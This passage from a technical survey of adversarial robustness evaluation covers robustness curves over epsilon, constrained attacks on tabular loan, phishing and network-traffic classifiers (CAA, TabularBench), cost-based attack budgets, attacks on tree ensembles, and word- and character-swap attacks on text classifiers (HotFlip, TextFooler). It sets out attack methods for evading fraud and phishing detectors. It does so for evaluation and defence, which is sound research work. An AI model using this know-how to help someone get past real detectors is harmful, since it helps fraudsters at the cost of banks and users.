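A is four points ahead at 8/255 and four points behind at 12/255. If both curves are straight between these values, they cross at 10/255. A leaderboard fixed at 8/255 would rank A first, although A loses its robustness much faster as epsilon grows. Someone who is sure that attackers can't exceed 8/255 should still prefer A.

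### The attack frontier

A curve from one weak attack would be misleadingly high at every ε. Scionis and colleagues therefore run many minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest distance that any of them finds for each input. The resulting curve is the attack frontier. For example, if one attack finds distances of 0.02 and 0.06 on two images and another finds 0.03 and 0.04, the frontier uses 0.02 and 0.04. It is the lowest curve these attacks can produce, but another attack could still lower it.

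Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so the group looked for smaller combinations that come close to the frontier. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. Starting with no attacks, their program repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest average improvement per added query. They chose the combinations using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. The combinations use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

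The Attack Optimality Index from *AttackBench* scores an attack by the area between its curve and a horizontal line at clean accuracy, divided by the same area for the frontier. An attack scores 100% if it matches the frontier at every ε.

The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The reference limits are 12 (ℓ1), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 8/255 (ℓ∞) on CIFAR-10, and 40 (ℓ1), 3.0 (ℓ2) and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet.

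| Norm | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the reference ε | Average robust accuracy at the reference ε, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new combinations are clearly stronger under ℓ2. AutoAttack is still slightly better on the usual ℓ∞ leaderboard test, and it uses fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image on each test network. However, each AutoAttack run gives only one point on the curve, so to compare whole curves the group had to run it at ten values of ε for each network and draw straight lines between the results.

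All the attacks in the pool use gradients and full access to the network. If a defence masks its gradients, every point on its curve may be too high, so a test with Square Attack or an adaptive attack is still needed.

### Ranking defences by area

Curves that cross don't give a single ranking of the networks. Scionis and colleagues rank them with the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they find the network that needs the largest perturbation before it makes an error. The sizes of these perturbations define the defence frontier, the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network for that image. A network's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the defence frontier.

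The area under a robustness–perturbation curve equals the average of the distances dᵢ, so the index can also be written as

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\sum_i d_i(f)}{\sum_i \max_g d_i(g)},$$

where g runs over all the networks in the comparison. The denominator is the same for every network, so the DOI ranks them by their average distance to an error.

Like any average, the DOI can be raised a lot by a few very robust images. It also gives equal weight to every ε, including values at which people would no longer agree with the original label. In the invented example, the areas are 11.4/255 for A and 13.5/255 for B, so B ranks first. If the area were measured only up to ε = 16/255, A would be just ahead, by 10.58/255 to 10.52/255. B's lead comes entirely from perturbations above 16/255, and studies have found that CIFAR-10 images can change class for people at 25/255 or 32/255. Using the DOI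 avoids choosing a single ε, but still requires a judgement about which values matter.

The group measured how far rankings under AutoAttack moved as ε changed. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten moved by at least two. Some movement is inevitable over a wide range of ε, because the ranking at an ε close to zero is by clean accuracy. With 1,000 test images, one percentage point of accuracy is only ten images, so chance probably explains part of the movement between closely matched networks.

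Changes in ranking above the usual epsilon are more worrying, because a standard test can't reveal them. Scionis and colleagues show one pair of networks that changes order this way under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and another under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, which they say is the only ℓ∞ case they observed. In the ImageNet pair, the network that led by 8.7 points under AutoAttack at 4/255 had almost the same DOI as the other, 75.0% against 74.1%.

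In the ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, the ranking of two networks also depends on whether they are compared at ε = 8/255 or over the full curve. At 8/255, a network from Gowal's group had a robust accuracy of 66.7%, slightly below the 67.9% of one from Cui's group. Over the full curve, Gowal's network had the higher DOI, 87.7% against 83.8%, so its curve must be higher at some other ε.

To save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one, the group suggests running only the 4,000-query attack on the new defence. If the new defence's curve is already below the established defence's 12,000-query curve, the tester can reject it, since more queries could only lower the new defence's curve further. This is sound as long as both defences face the same pool of attacks. An attack outside the pool might lower the established defence's curve instead.

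### Robustness in several norms

Even a full curve covers only one norm. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by DOI under each of four norms. The table shows the ranks of five of these networks, labelled with their developers' surnames.

| Network | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
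| Jiang | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Zhong | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Each of the four networks trained in a single norm ranked first in that norm but much lower in at least one other. Gowal's network kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ but only 7.8% at the ℓ1 limit of 12. That ℓ1 limit lets an attacker change a dozen colour values across the whole brightness range, and training with small ℓ∞ perturbations never includes such changes. Training in three norms at once helped Maini's network under ℓ0 and ℓ1, but it ranked only 15th under ℓ∞.

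Robustness carried over between norms better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Developers had trained all ten networks against ℓ∞ perturbations, and the same five took the top five places under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Three networks from one group were near the top in all four norms. So the conflict between norms on CIFAR-10 is not a general rule, but a tester can't assume that a good score in one norm means a good score in another.

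### Who sets the threshold

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't specify a norm, an ε or a maximum success rate. Article 15 lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, and calls on the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose, so they must choose a limit before seeing the results.

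These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

In the United States, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is voluntary guidance. It gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences but doesn't set a required ε or a pass mark.

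A company that tests an image classifier under either text has to choose the norm, the scale and ε itself. To check whether ε is too large, it can ask people, preferably ones who did not help build the classifier, to label a sample of its own attacked images.

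## Tabular classifiers: loans, web addresses and network traffic

Banks, hospitals and network operators often classify rows of a table instead of images. Each row, or record, describes one loan, patient or connection, and each column holds one feature. PGD can run on a record because a record, like an image, is a list of numbers. But the altered record may describe a loan that no bank could issue or a web address that nobody could register.

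### What a loan record rules out

Take a loan of 10,000 with 36 monthly instalments at 12% a year, or 1% a month. With amount P, monthly rate r and n months, the instalment is

$$m = \frac{Pr}{1-(1+r)^{-n}} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.01}{1-1.01^{-36}} = 332.14.$$

Suppose an attack raises the amount to 10,300 but leaves the instalment at 332.14, and the classifier's output changes from "reject" to "approve". The new record is impossible because a loan of 10,300 at 12% has an instalment of 342.11. An instalment of 332.14 would imply a rate of about 10%. A bank that calculates the instalment itself would never feed this record to its classifier, so an applicant could not benefit from the changed output.

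The same ε also allows changes of very different sizes in different columns. If a program rescales an income column from a range of 0 to 1,000,000 to a range of 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 allows a change of 30,000. That can more than double an income of 25,000 but changes an income of 900,000 by only about 3%. In an age column running from 18 to 98 and rescaled the same way, the same ε allows a change of 2.4 years. The allowed change also depends on the other records in the table. If the highest income were 200,000, ε = 0.03 would allow a change of only 6,000.

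Yes-or-no columns have the opposite problem. Suppose a column contains 1 if the applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise. If the tester rounds the attacked value to the nearest whole number, an ε below 0.5 can't flip it, because a 0 stays below 0.5 and rounds back to 0. An ε just above 0.5 lets the attack flip every such column at once, but also lets it change the income by more than 500,000.

Programs usually encode a category such as type of job with one-hot coding, which gives each option its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. PGD can turn (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), which doesn't represent any job. A real change of job lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so its ℓ2 length is √2, or about 1.41, for any pair of jobs.

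The attacker also can't change some of the columns. Applicants can ask for a smaller loan, but they can't edit the features that the lender calculates.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that "imperceptible" means anything for tabular data. They give the example of a fraudster who makes a $200 payment from an Android phone. It is unclear whether changing the amount to $201 or switching to an iPhone would be imperceptible. If the fraudster gets $2,000 past the detector instead of $200, the attack has worked, however visible the change.

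Finally, many tabular classifiers are built from decision trees, which give PGD no gradient to follow.

### Constrained Adaptive Attack

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents CAA, an attack that accepts an altered record only if it follows the rules of its table. The rules cover which columns are fixed, the range of each column, whether it holds whole numbers or categories, and how columns relate to one another. CAA first runs a fast gradient search called CAPGD, then a slower evolutionary search called MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

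A gradient search needs a measure of how badly a record breaks a rule, so the attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it. The table shows the main conversions, with loan examples. They come from an earlier version of the attack, described in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023).

| Rule | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total: 2 |
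| a = b | \|a − b\| | instalment of 332.14 where the formula gives 342.11: 9.97 |
| both of two rules hold | sum of the two penalties | the two faults above: 11.97 |
| at least one of two rules holds | smaller of the two penalties | the two faults above: 2 |

CAPGD then climbs the classification loss minus the penalties,

$$L'(x) = L(\theta, x, y) - \sum_{\omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega),$$

where ω runs over the rules. The whole attack works as follows.

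1. Set aside the records that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. Start CAPGD from the original record, and make another run from a random point within ε.
3. Take a step along the gradient of L′, leaving the fixed columns alone, and project the result back into the ε-ball. The step size follows Auto-PGD's rule.
4. Repair the record. Wherever a rule defines one column by a formula, recalculate that column from the others. In the loan example, this replaces 332.14 with 342.11.
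5. After ten steps, accept the record only if the classifier gets it wrong, it obeys every rule and it lies within ε. The last check matters because a repair can push the record back outside the limit.
6. Pass the remaining records to MOEVA. For each one, it keeps a population of 200 altered versions and breeds 100 new ones per generation. It favours versions that lower the classifier's score for the correct class, stay close to the original and break few rules.
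7. After 100 generations, apply the same three checks. Count the record as robust only if both searches have failed.

MOEVA uses only the classifier's scores, so it also works on models without gradients. But it often fails to satisfy exact equations, because a random mutation seldom produces the one value they require. In the 2023 tests on one loan classifier, Simonetto and colleagues found that MOEVA's records satisfied two of the equality rules only 31.7% and 8.2% of the time, while CAPGD's records always satisfied them.

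### How well the attack works

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested CAA on the first four datasets in the table below. The fifth comes from a benchmark they published later in 2024.

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Relations between features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | predict which loans will go unpaid | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| WiDS | predict which intensive-care patients will die | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |
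| CTU | detect traffic from hijacked computers | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | detect malicious programs | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

In the URL data, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. In the CTU data, the attacker can't reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes.

They trained five kinds of neural network on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind language models. RLN learns a separate penalty for each weight, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in missing values. All five are about as accurate on these tasks as XGBoost, a popular tree-based method.

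The limit was an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 in every case. Changing a category in plain one-hot columns moves the input a distance of 1.41, so the limit would rule out every such change unless the program scaled those columns down.

The researchers attacked only the class that an attacker would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or bad loans. The "clean" column below therefore gives the share of that class the network detects without an attack, and the other columns give the share it still detects under attack. BF* is an earlier attack that searches through possible edits one column of the input at a time.

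| Dataset and network | Clean | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 93.8% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 93.2% | 58.2% | 58.0% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 38.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
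| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CTU, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

CAA beat every other attack in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, tied for best in five, and lost to BF* by 0.6 points in one. (The paper's abstract gives 17 wins.) CAPGD and MOEVA complement each other. CAPGD broke 477 records that neither MOEVA nor BF* could break, and MOEVA broke 953 that neither CAPGD nor BF* could.

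Running CAPGD, the faster search, first also saves time. Against the RLN loan classifier, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50. On CTU, CAPGD never succeeds, so running it first makes CAA slightly slower than MOEVA alone. BF* was the slowest attack on most networks. Against TabNet on the hospital data, it took 10,472 seconds, about 418 times as long as CAA.

Simonetto and colleagues also report that CAPGD lowers accuracy by up to 81 points more than earlier gradient attacks. The 81-point gap comes from the TabTransformer phishing classifier, where the older constrained attack, CPGD, left accuracy at 91.9% and CAPGD cut it to 10.9%. But in the 2023 version of the work, CPGD had cut accuracy to 21.8%, which would reduce the gap to about 11 points. The network seems to be the same one, since its accuracy is 93.6% without an attack and 18.2% under MOEVA in both papers. CPGD's results may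 differ because its 2023 formula rescales the gradient to a fixed length and its 2024 formula doesn't. CAPGD is still the better attack on this network, but most of the 81 points apparently come from a weak baseline.

CAA also fails a basic check, that an attack's success should never fall as ε grows. On the STG loan classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5, so at the larger limit the attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the records.

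### Two opposite errors

Ignoring the rules that valid records must obey can make an attack look too strong, and relying on a gradient search alone can make the classifier look too robust. Suppose a gradient attack changes the answer on 900 of 1,000 correctly classified records, but only 100 of the altered records obey the rules. The valid attack success rate is 10% rather than 90%, because the other 800 altered records can't exist. The 10% is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable records, but the 90% success rate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A search designed around the rules might find valid adversarial records for 600 of the 1,000, so a tester can't conclude from the 10% rate that the classifier withstands attack on the remaining 900.

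In 2023 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran each attack with and without knowledge of the rules relating the columns, and counted invalid records as failed attacks. Without that knowledge, CAPGD found no valid adversarial record for any of three ordinarily trained loan classifiers. MOEVA reduced the RLN loan classifier's accuracy to 54.2% without the knowledge and 0.6% with it. On the phishing data, which has simpler rules, MOEVA reduced RLN's accuracy to 24.3% without it and 23.6% with it. How much the rules matter therefore depends on the table, and nobody can predict it from the attack alone.

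The RLN classifier for CTU network traffic shows the other error. It detects 97.8% of the hostile traffic, and CAPGD doesn't lower that at all. MOEVA with its standard settings lowers it only to 94.0%, so the classifier still looks very robust. Doubling the generations from 100 to 200 lowers accuracy to 24.1%, and also doubling the new candidates per generation lowers it to 1.0%. The classifier was fragile, but the earlier attacks stopped too early to show it. TabTransformer stayed at 95.3% in the same test, which is better evidence of robustness than any single run with the standard settings.

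More search doesn't always make an attack stronger. On the RLN loan classifier, the same fourfold increase in MOEVA's budget raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 7.6%, so it makes sense to keep the successes from every run.

An attacker also needs to know how the columns are related. Simonetto and colleagues tried attacks in which the attacker had no access to the target and trained a substitute network. On phishing addresses and loans, these attacks worked against ordinarily trained classifiers even when the attacker's training data only resembled the target's. When the attacker didn't know the relations between columns, every such attack on the loan classifiers failed. Checking incoming records for impossible combinations therefore helps defend against a careless attacker, but an applicant can easily look up the formula for a loan instalment.

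### TabularBench

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) presents TabularBench, a public leaderboard modelled on RobustBench, with CAA as its standard test. The leaderboard covers more than 200 networks on the five datasets. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under CAA for phishing addresses and loans, after ordinary and adversarial training.

| Network | URL, ordinary | URL, adversarial | LCLD, ordinary | LCLD, adversarial |
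|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% / 8.9% | 93.9% / 56.7% | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% |
| RLN | 94.4% / 10.8% | 95.2% / 56.2% | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% / 49.5% | 93.4% / 69.8% | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% |
| STG | 93.3% / 58.0% | 94.3% / 90.0% | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% |
| TabNet | 93.4% / 11.0% | 99.5% / 91.8% | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

After ordinary training, clean accuracy barely predicts robustness. The five phishing classifiers are within two points of one another on unmodified addresses, but their accuracy under attack ranges from 8.9% to 58.0%. RLN is the most accurate on unmodified addresses and one of the most fragile under attack.

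Adversarial training helps in most of these cases and, unlike on CIFAR-10, often doesn't lower clean accuracy. The training examples don't have to be valid records, which are much harder to produce. Training the TabTransformer loan classifier on ordinary PGD examples, which ignored the relations between columns, raised its accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%.

The results for TabNet need more caution. All the figures cover only the class an attacker would want to disguise, so a program that called every address phishing would score 100% with or without an attack. Adversarial training may have pushed TabNet towards that behaviour on phishing, where it now detects 99.5% of the bad addresses. On loans it had the opposite effect, and TabNet no longer flags any bad loans. Anyone choosing a model from this benchmark also needs to know how many harmless records it flags.

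The researchers also enlarged the training data with synthetic records. Five of their six methods use a trained generator. The sixth, Cutmix, swaps a random half of the columns between two records of the same class. The generator CTGAN gave the best clean accuracy on every task, but Cutmix most often gave the best robustness after adversarial training, in seven of 20 combinations of dataset and network. Using no synthetic data was best in four combinations.

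With adversarial training and synthetic data, clean accuracy predicted robustness much better. On the loan data, the correlation between the two rose from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this correlation is to be expected, since accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, and a well-defended classifier keeps most of its clean accuracy under attack. Relying on the correlation instead of running the attack would still be risky. After adversarial training, VIME's clean accuracy on loans is only eight points below TabTransformer's, but its accuracy under attack is 60 points below.

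Simonetto and colleagues call all the malware classifiers completely robust because CAA hardly lowered their accuracy, even after ordinary training. This seems premature because the malware data are hard for any search to handle, with 24,222 columns and relations that each involve most of them. The RLN classifier for network traffic looked nearly as robust until MOEVA ran for longer.

### Image attacks on tables

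Many studies still apply the image attacks to tables unchanged. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing five attacks on four kinds of model and 11 datasets. FGSM, BIM (Kurakin's basic iterative method) and PGD work under an ℓ∞ limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for a small ℓ2 change.

Besides attack success, He and colleagues measured how conspicuous the altered records were in four ways: the number of columns changed, the ℓ2 distance, the change in columns that normally vary little, and the share of altered records that are statistical outliers. The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between columns. A height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 45 kilograms are each fairly ordinary, but a person with both would be an outlier.

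The ℓ∞ attacks succeeded more often, but their changes were easy to detect. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, nearly all the records they produced were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner attack often failed, so the researchers judged that DeepFool best balanced success and concealment.

An inconspicuous input can still be invalid. The loan of 10,300 with an instalment of 332.14 would probably pass an outlier test, because the figures are only 3% from a correct pair, but a simple calculation shows that they don't match. The benchmark doesn't require attacks to respect relations between columns. At ε = 0.3, the value used to compare ℓ∞ attacks, they also can't change a category if the result is rounded. PGD still altered about half of the one-hot entries. He and colleagues suggest that projection helps PGD move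 through categories, but its random start may be the simpler explanation. The start moves each 0 or 1 up or down at random, and clipping undoes the half of the changes that leave the valid range.

*TabAttackBench* calculates attack success rates over all inputs, including those the model misclassified before the attack. On Higgs, a particle physics dataset, logistic regression has a clean accuracy of 63.66%, so an attack that changed nothing would have a success rate of 36.34%.

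In one experiment, BIM became less successful against FTTransformer, another attention-based network, as ε grew. On one dataset its success rate fell from 100% to about 40%. The decline disappeared when He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. Someone who had tested only at the largest ε with the original settings would have overestimated the network's robustness.

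*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, February 2026) reports results with the same kind of problem. Rajhans and Khawarey trained a small neural network on about 11,000 web addresses and another on 175,000 records of network traffic, then attacked both with ordinary FGSM and PGD. They scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and used ε values up to 0.3.

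On the web addresses, FGSM lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.30 at ε = 0.3, while PGD lowered it only to about 0.72. Rajhans and Khawarey argue that projection makes PGD more conservative on data scaled in this way. A simpler explanation is the step size, which also weakened PGD in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. If PGD started from the original record, its ten steps of 0.01 could cover at most 0.1, a third of the limit. The FGSM result shows that the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 is at most 0.30, so the 0.72 reflects the attack's settings and isn't a valid measure of robustness.

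The paper's summary measure, the Robustness Index, is the average accuracy over all values of ε from 0 to 0.3. After adversarial training, the network-traffic classifier has an index of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD, but its clean accuracy is 0.73. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so either the figures contain a mistake or the attacks were turning wrong answers into right ones, as FGSM does when labels leak.

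The study shows that small changes to the scaled features can make these two networks fail, but not that anyone could make those changes to a real web address. One influential feature is the number of dashes. If its standard deviation were two dashes, ε = 0.3 would allow an attacker to add up to 0.6 of a dash. Rajhans and Khawarey describe their threat model as a realistic upper bound on what attackers can do, but a real phisher could easily add five dashes, which the limit forbids.

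### Budgets in money

Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker's spending instead of the distance. Each change to a column has a cost, c, and the attacker can make any set of changes with a total cost of at most ε, which is now an amount of money. Costs can differ by direction. For example, making a social media account look older may require buying an old one, while making it look newer only requires registering a new one. A spending limit also handles categories, which are awkward to measure by distance, because switching to a different phone has a price too.

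Unlike an altered image, an altered record doesn't have to keep its original meaning. If a fraudster changes the phone number, card and email address, the record changes a lot, but the payment is still fraud.

A fixed budget treats every record as equally valuable, although a fraudster will spend more to get a larger payment through. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the utility of an attack as its gain minus its cost,

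$$u = g(x) - c(x, x'),$$

and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. This is the same as giving each record its own budget, g(x) − τ. With a margin of zero, an attack that costs $300 isn't worth making on a $200 payment, but on a $2,000 payment it leaves a profit of $1,700.

The distinction also affects defences. They found that adversarial training with the same budget for every record can reduce robustness against attackers who care about profit, whereas training with budgets based on gain worked well against both kinds of attacker. A success rate that counts all records equally would hide this, because missing one $2,000 fraud can cost more than is saved by stopping nine $200 frauds.

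The defender doesn't know the attacker's prices, but Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, since a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. Prices can fall, though, and a budget based on this year's black-market rates may be too small next year. Choosing ε = 0.03 also requires a guess, but a fraud team can at least investigate prices.

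Their experiments avoid columns that depend on one another, so that the total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each column. The loan record would break that assumption, because changing the amount also changes the instalment. CAA handles such dependencies but measures the change by ℓ2 distance rather than cost. A realistic test of a loan classifier would need to account for both the dependencies between columns and the cost of changing them.

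### Tree models

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 40,000, and each path through them ends in a leaf with a fixed score. An ensemble such as XGBoost adds up the scores of many trees. Raising an income from 38,000 to 38,500 changes no test result, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore stays at its starting point, as it does against a defence that rounds its inputs, even though an income of 40,001 would change the result.

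For a single decision tree, a tester can find the exact size of the smallest change that flips the answer. Each leaf covers a box in the space of possible records, so the tester measures the distance from the record to every box with the other answer and takes the shortest. An ensemble is harder because the boxes of different trees overlap. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of boxes, though most have no point in common. A solver like the one Tjeng and colleagues used on small networks can still give an exact answer in principle, with a yes-or-no variable for each question in the trees.

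Search attacks avoid the problem because they only need the ensemble's score. The one by Kireev and colleagues treats the possible records as a network in which two records are linked if they differ in one column. From the current record, it tries every affordable change to a single column, picks the one that lowers the fraud score most per dollar, and repeats until the classifier gives the wrong answer or the money runs out. For numerical columns, it tries only a grid of values. A coarser grid makes the search faster, but the search will miss any adversarial record between two grid points.

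Suppose a detector flags any payment with a fraud score above 0.50 and gives one payment a score of 0.80. The attacker has $25 to spend. The table shows invented prices and scores.

| Changes made | Total cost | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | 0.80 |
| email | $1 | 0.75 |
| device | $10 | 0.60 |
| card | $20 | 0.45 |
| email and device | $11 | 0.52 |
| email and card | $21 | 0.38 |

The new email address lowers the score by 0.05 per dollar, more than twice as much as either alternative, so the search chooses it first. After that change, the device lowers the score by 0.023 per dollar and the card by 0.0185, so the search chooses the device. The score is now 0.52, still above the threshold, and the remaining $14 isn't enough to buy a new card. The search fails, although changing only the card would have worked.

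Keeping several candidates at each stage instead of one would avoid this. Kireev and colleagues tried keeping 10 and 100 on Twitter bot and card payment data, and the success rates stayed the same to within a percentage point. The larger searches took proportionally longer, so they kept only one. But their figures are averages over logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, so the larger searches could still have made a difference on the trees. In the payment data, the attacker could change only three features (the card type, the email domain and the device), which leaves few ways for a greedy search to go wrong. The wider search is worth running at least once on a tree ensemble with many changeable columns.

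## Text classifiers: why a small step between words does not exist

Text classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news articles into topics such as sport and business. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but no word lies a tenth of the way from "good" to "fine", so the attacker has to replace a word, misspell it or leave it alone.

A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single characters. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (usually hundreds) that represents the token inside the network. Everything after the lookup is ordinary arithmetic, so the loss has a gradient with respect to each embedding, and PGD can run on embeddings just as it runs on pixels. However, it is difficult for the attacker to turn the altered embeddings back into text.

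### A step that ends between words

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "good" at (1, 0), "fine" at (0.7, 0.1) and "odd" at (0.2, 0.3). A classifier correctly labels the review "The acting was good" as positive, and the gradient of the loss at the embedding of "good" is (−2, 1).

One PGD step of size 0.1 lowers the first number and raises the second, giving (0.9, 0.1). By the linear approximation, the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. But no word has this embedding. The nearest word is still "good", at a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for "fine" and 0.73 for "odd". Converting the point back to text therefore gives the original review, and the loss returns to its original value.

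Under ℓ∞, "fine" is 0.3 away from "good" and "odd" is 0.8 away. For any ε below 0.3, the permitted region contains no other word, so any error PGD finds there is at a point that no text can produce. If the gradient stays the same, a second step takes PGD to (0.8, 0.2), where the nearest word is "fine", which is outside the permitted region at ε = 0.2.

An ε large enough to include synonyms may also include opposites. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in a network they had first trained as a language model. They explain that both adjectives can describe the same nouns, so language-model training tends to give them similar embeddings.

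### Swaps guided by the gradient

Instead of taking a step and looking for a word nearby, an attacker can use the gradient to score the words themselves. The attack in *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much the loss would rise if token b replaced token a:

$$\mathrm{score}(a \to b) = (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L,$$

where e is a token's embedding. The table gives the scores for the two possible replacements for "good", along with each word's cosine similarity to "good".

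| Replacement | Change in embedding | Score | Cosine similarity to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.99 |
| "odd" | (−0.8, 0.3) | 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 | 0.55 |

The attack would choose "odd", which changes the meaning. "The acting was odd" is hardly praise, so a classifier that now answers "negative" may well be right. The score is also a linear estimate, like the one FGSM uses, and is less reliable for a large step such as the one to "odd".

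Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the attack mainly for classifiers that read text one character at a time. One forward and one backward pass through the network give a score for every possible single-character replacement. Trying each replacement separately would take 13,800 forward passes for a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70. To make several changes, the attack keeps the ten most promising sets of changes so far and recomputes the gradient after each addition. It treats insertions and deletions as a series of replacements that shift the rest of the word.

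"HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification" tests its attack on AG News, a collection of short news articles in four topics, changing up to 10% of the characters. The attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the articles. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. The attack avoided changes that produced another word in the vocabulary. People could still read the altered articles and named their topics with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49% for unaltered ones.

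Whole words were much harder to attack. For a classifier of film-review sentences, the group allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech. This rule would reject "odd" in the example and keep "fine". They also excluded stop words, such as "the" and "to", and other forms of the same word. One or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of these, a sarcastic reviewer calls "Enigma" a good name for such an obscure film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier label the review positive.

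Without such rules, gradient-guided swaps often produce nonsense. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found this for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Swaps proposed by a masked language model, which predicts the missing word in a sentence, were much more readable and still fooled the scoring models.

### Ranked synonyms: TextFooler

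TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), sends texts to the classifier and uses the probabilities it returns, so it needs no gradient. For a text that the classifier gets right, the attack works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and query the classifier. A word's importance is the fall in the probability of the correct class when the word is missing. If the deletion changes the prediction, add the rise in the probability of the new class.
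2. Rank the words by importance and remove stop words.
3. Take the most important word left and list up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The attack uses its own embeddings for this, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.
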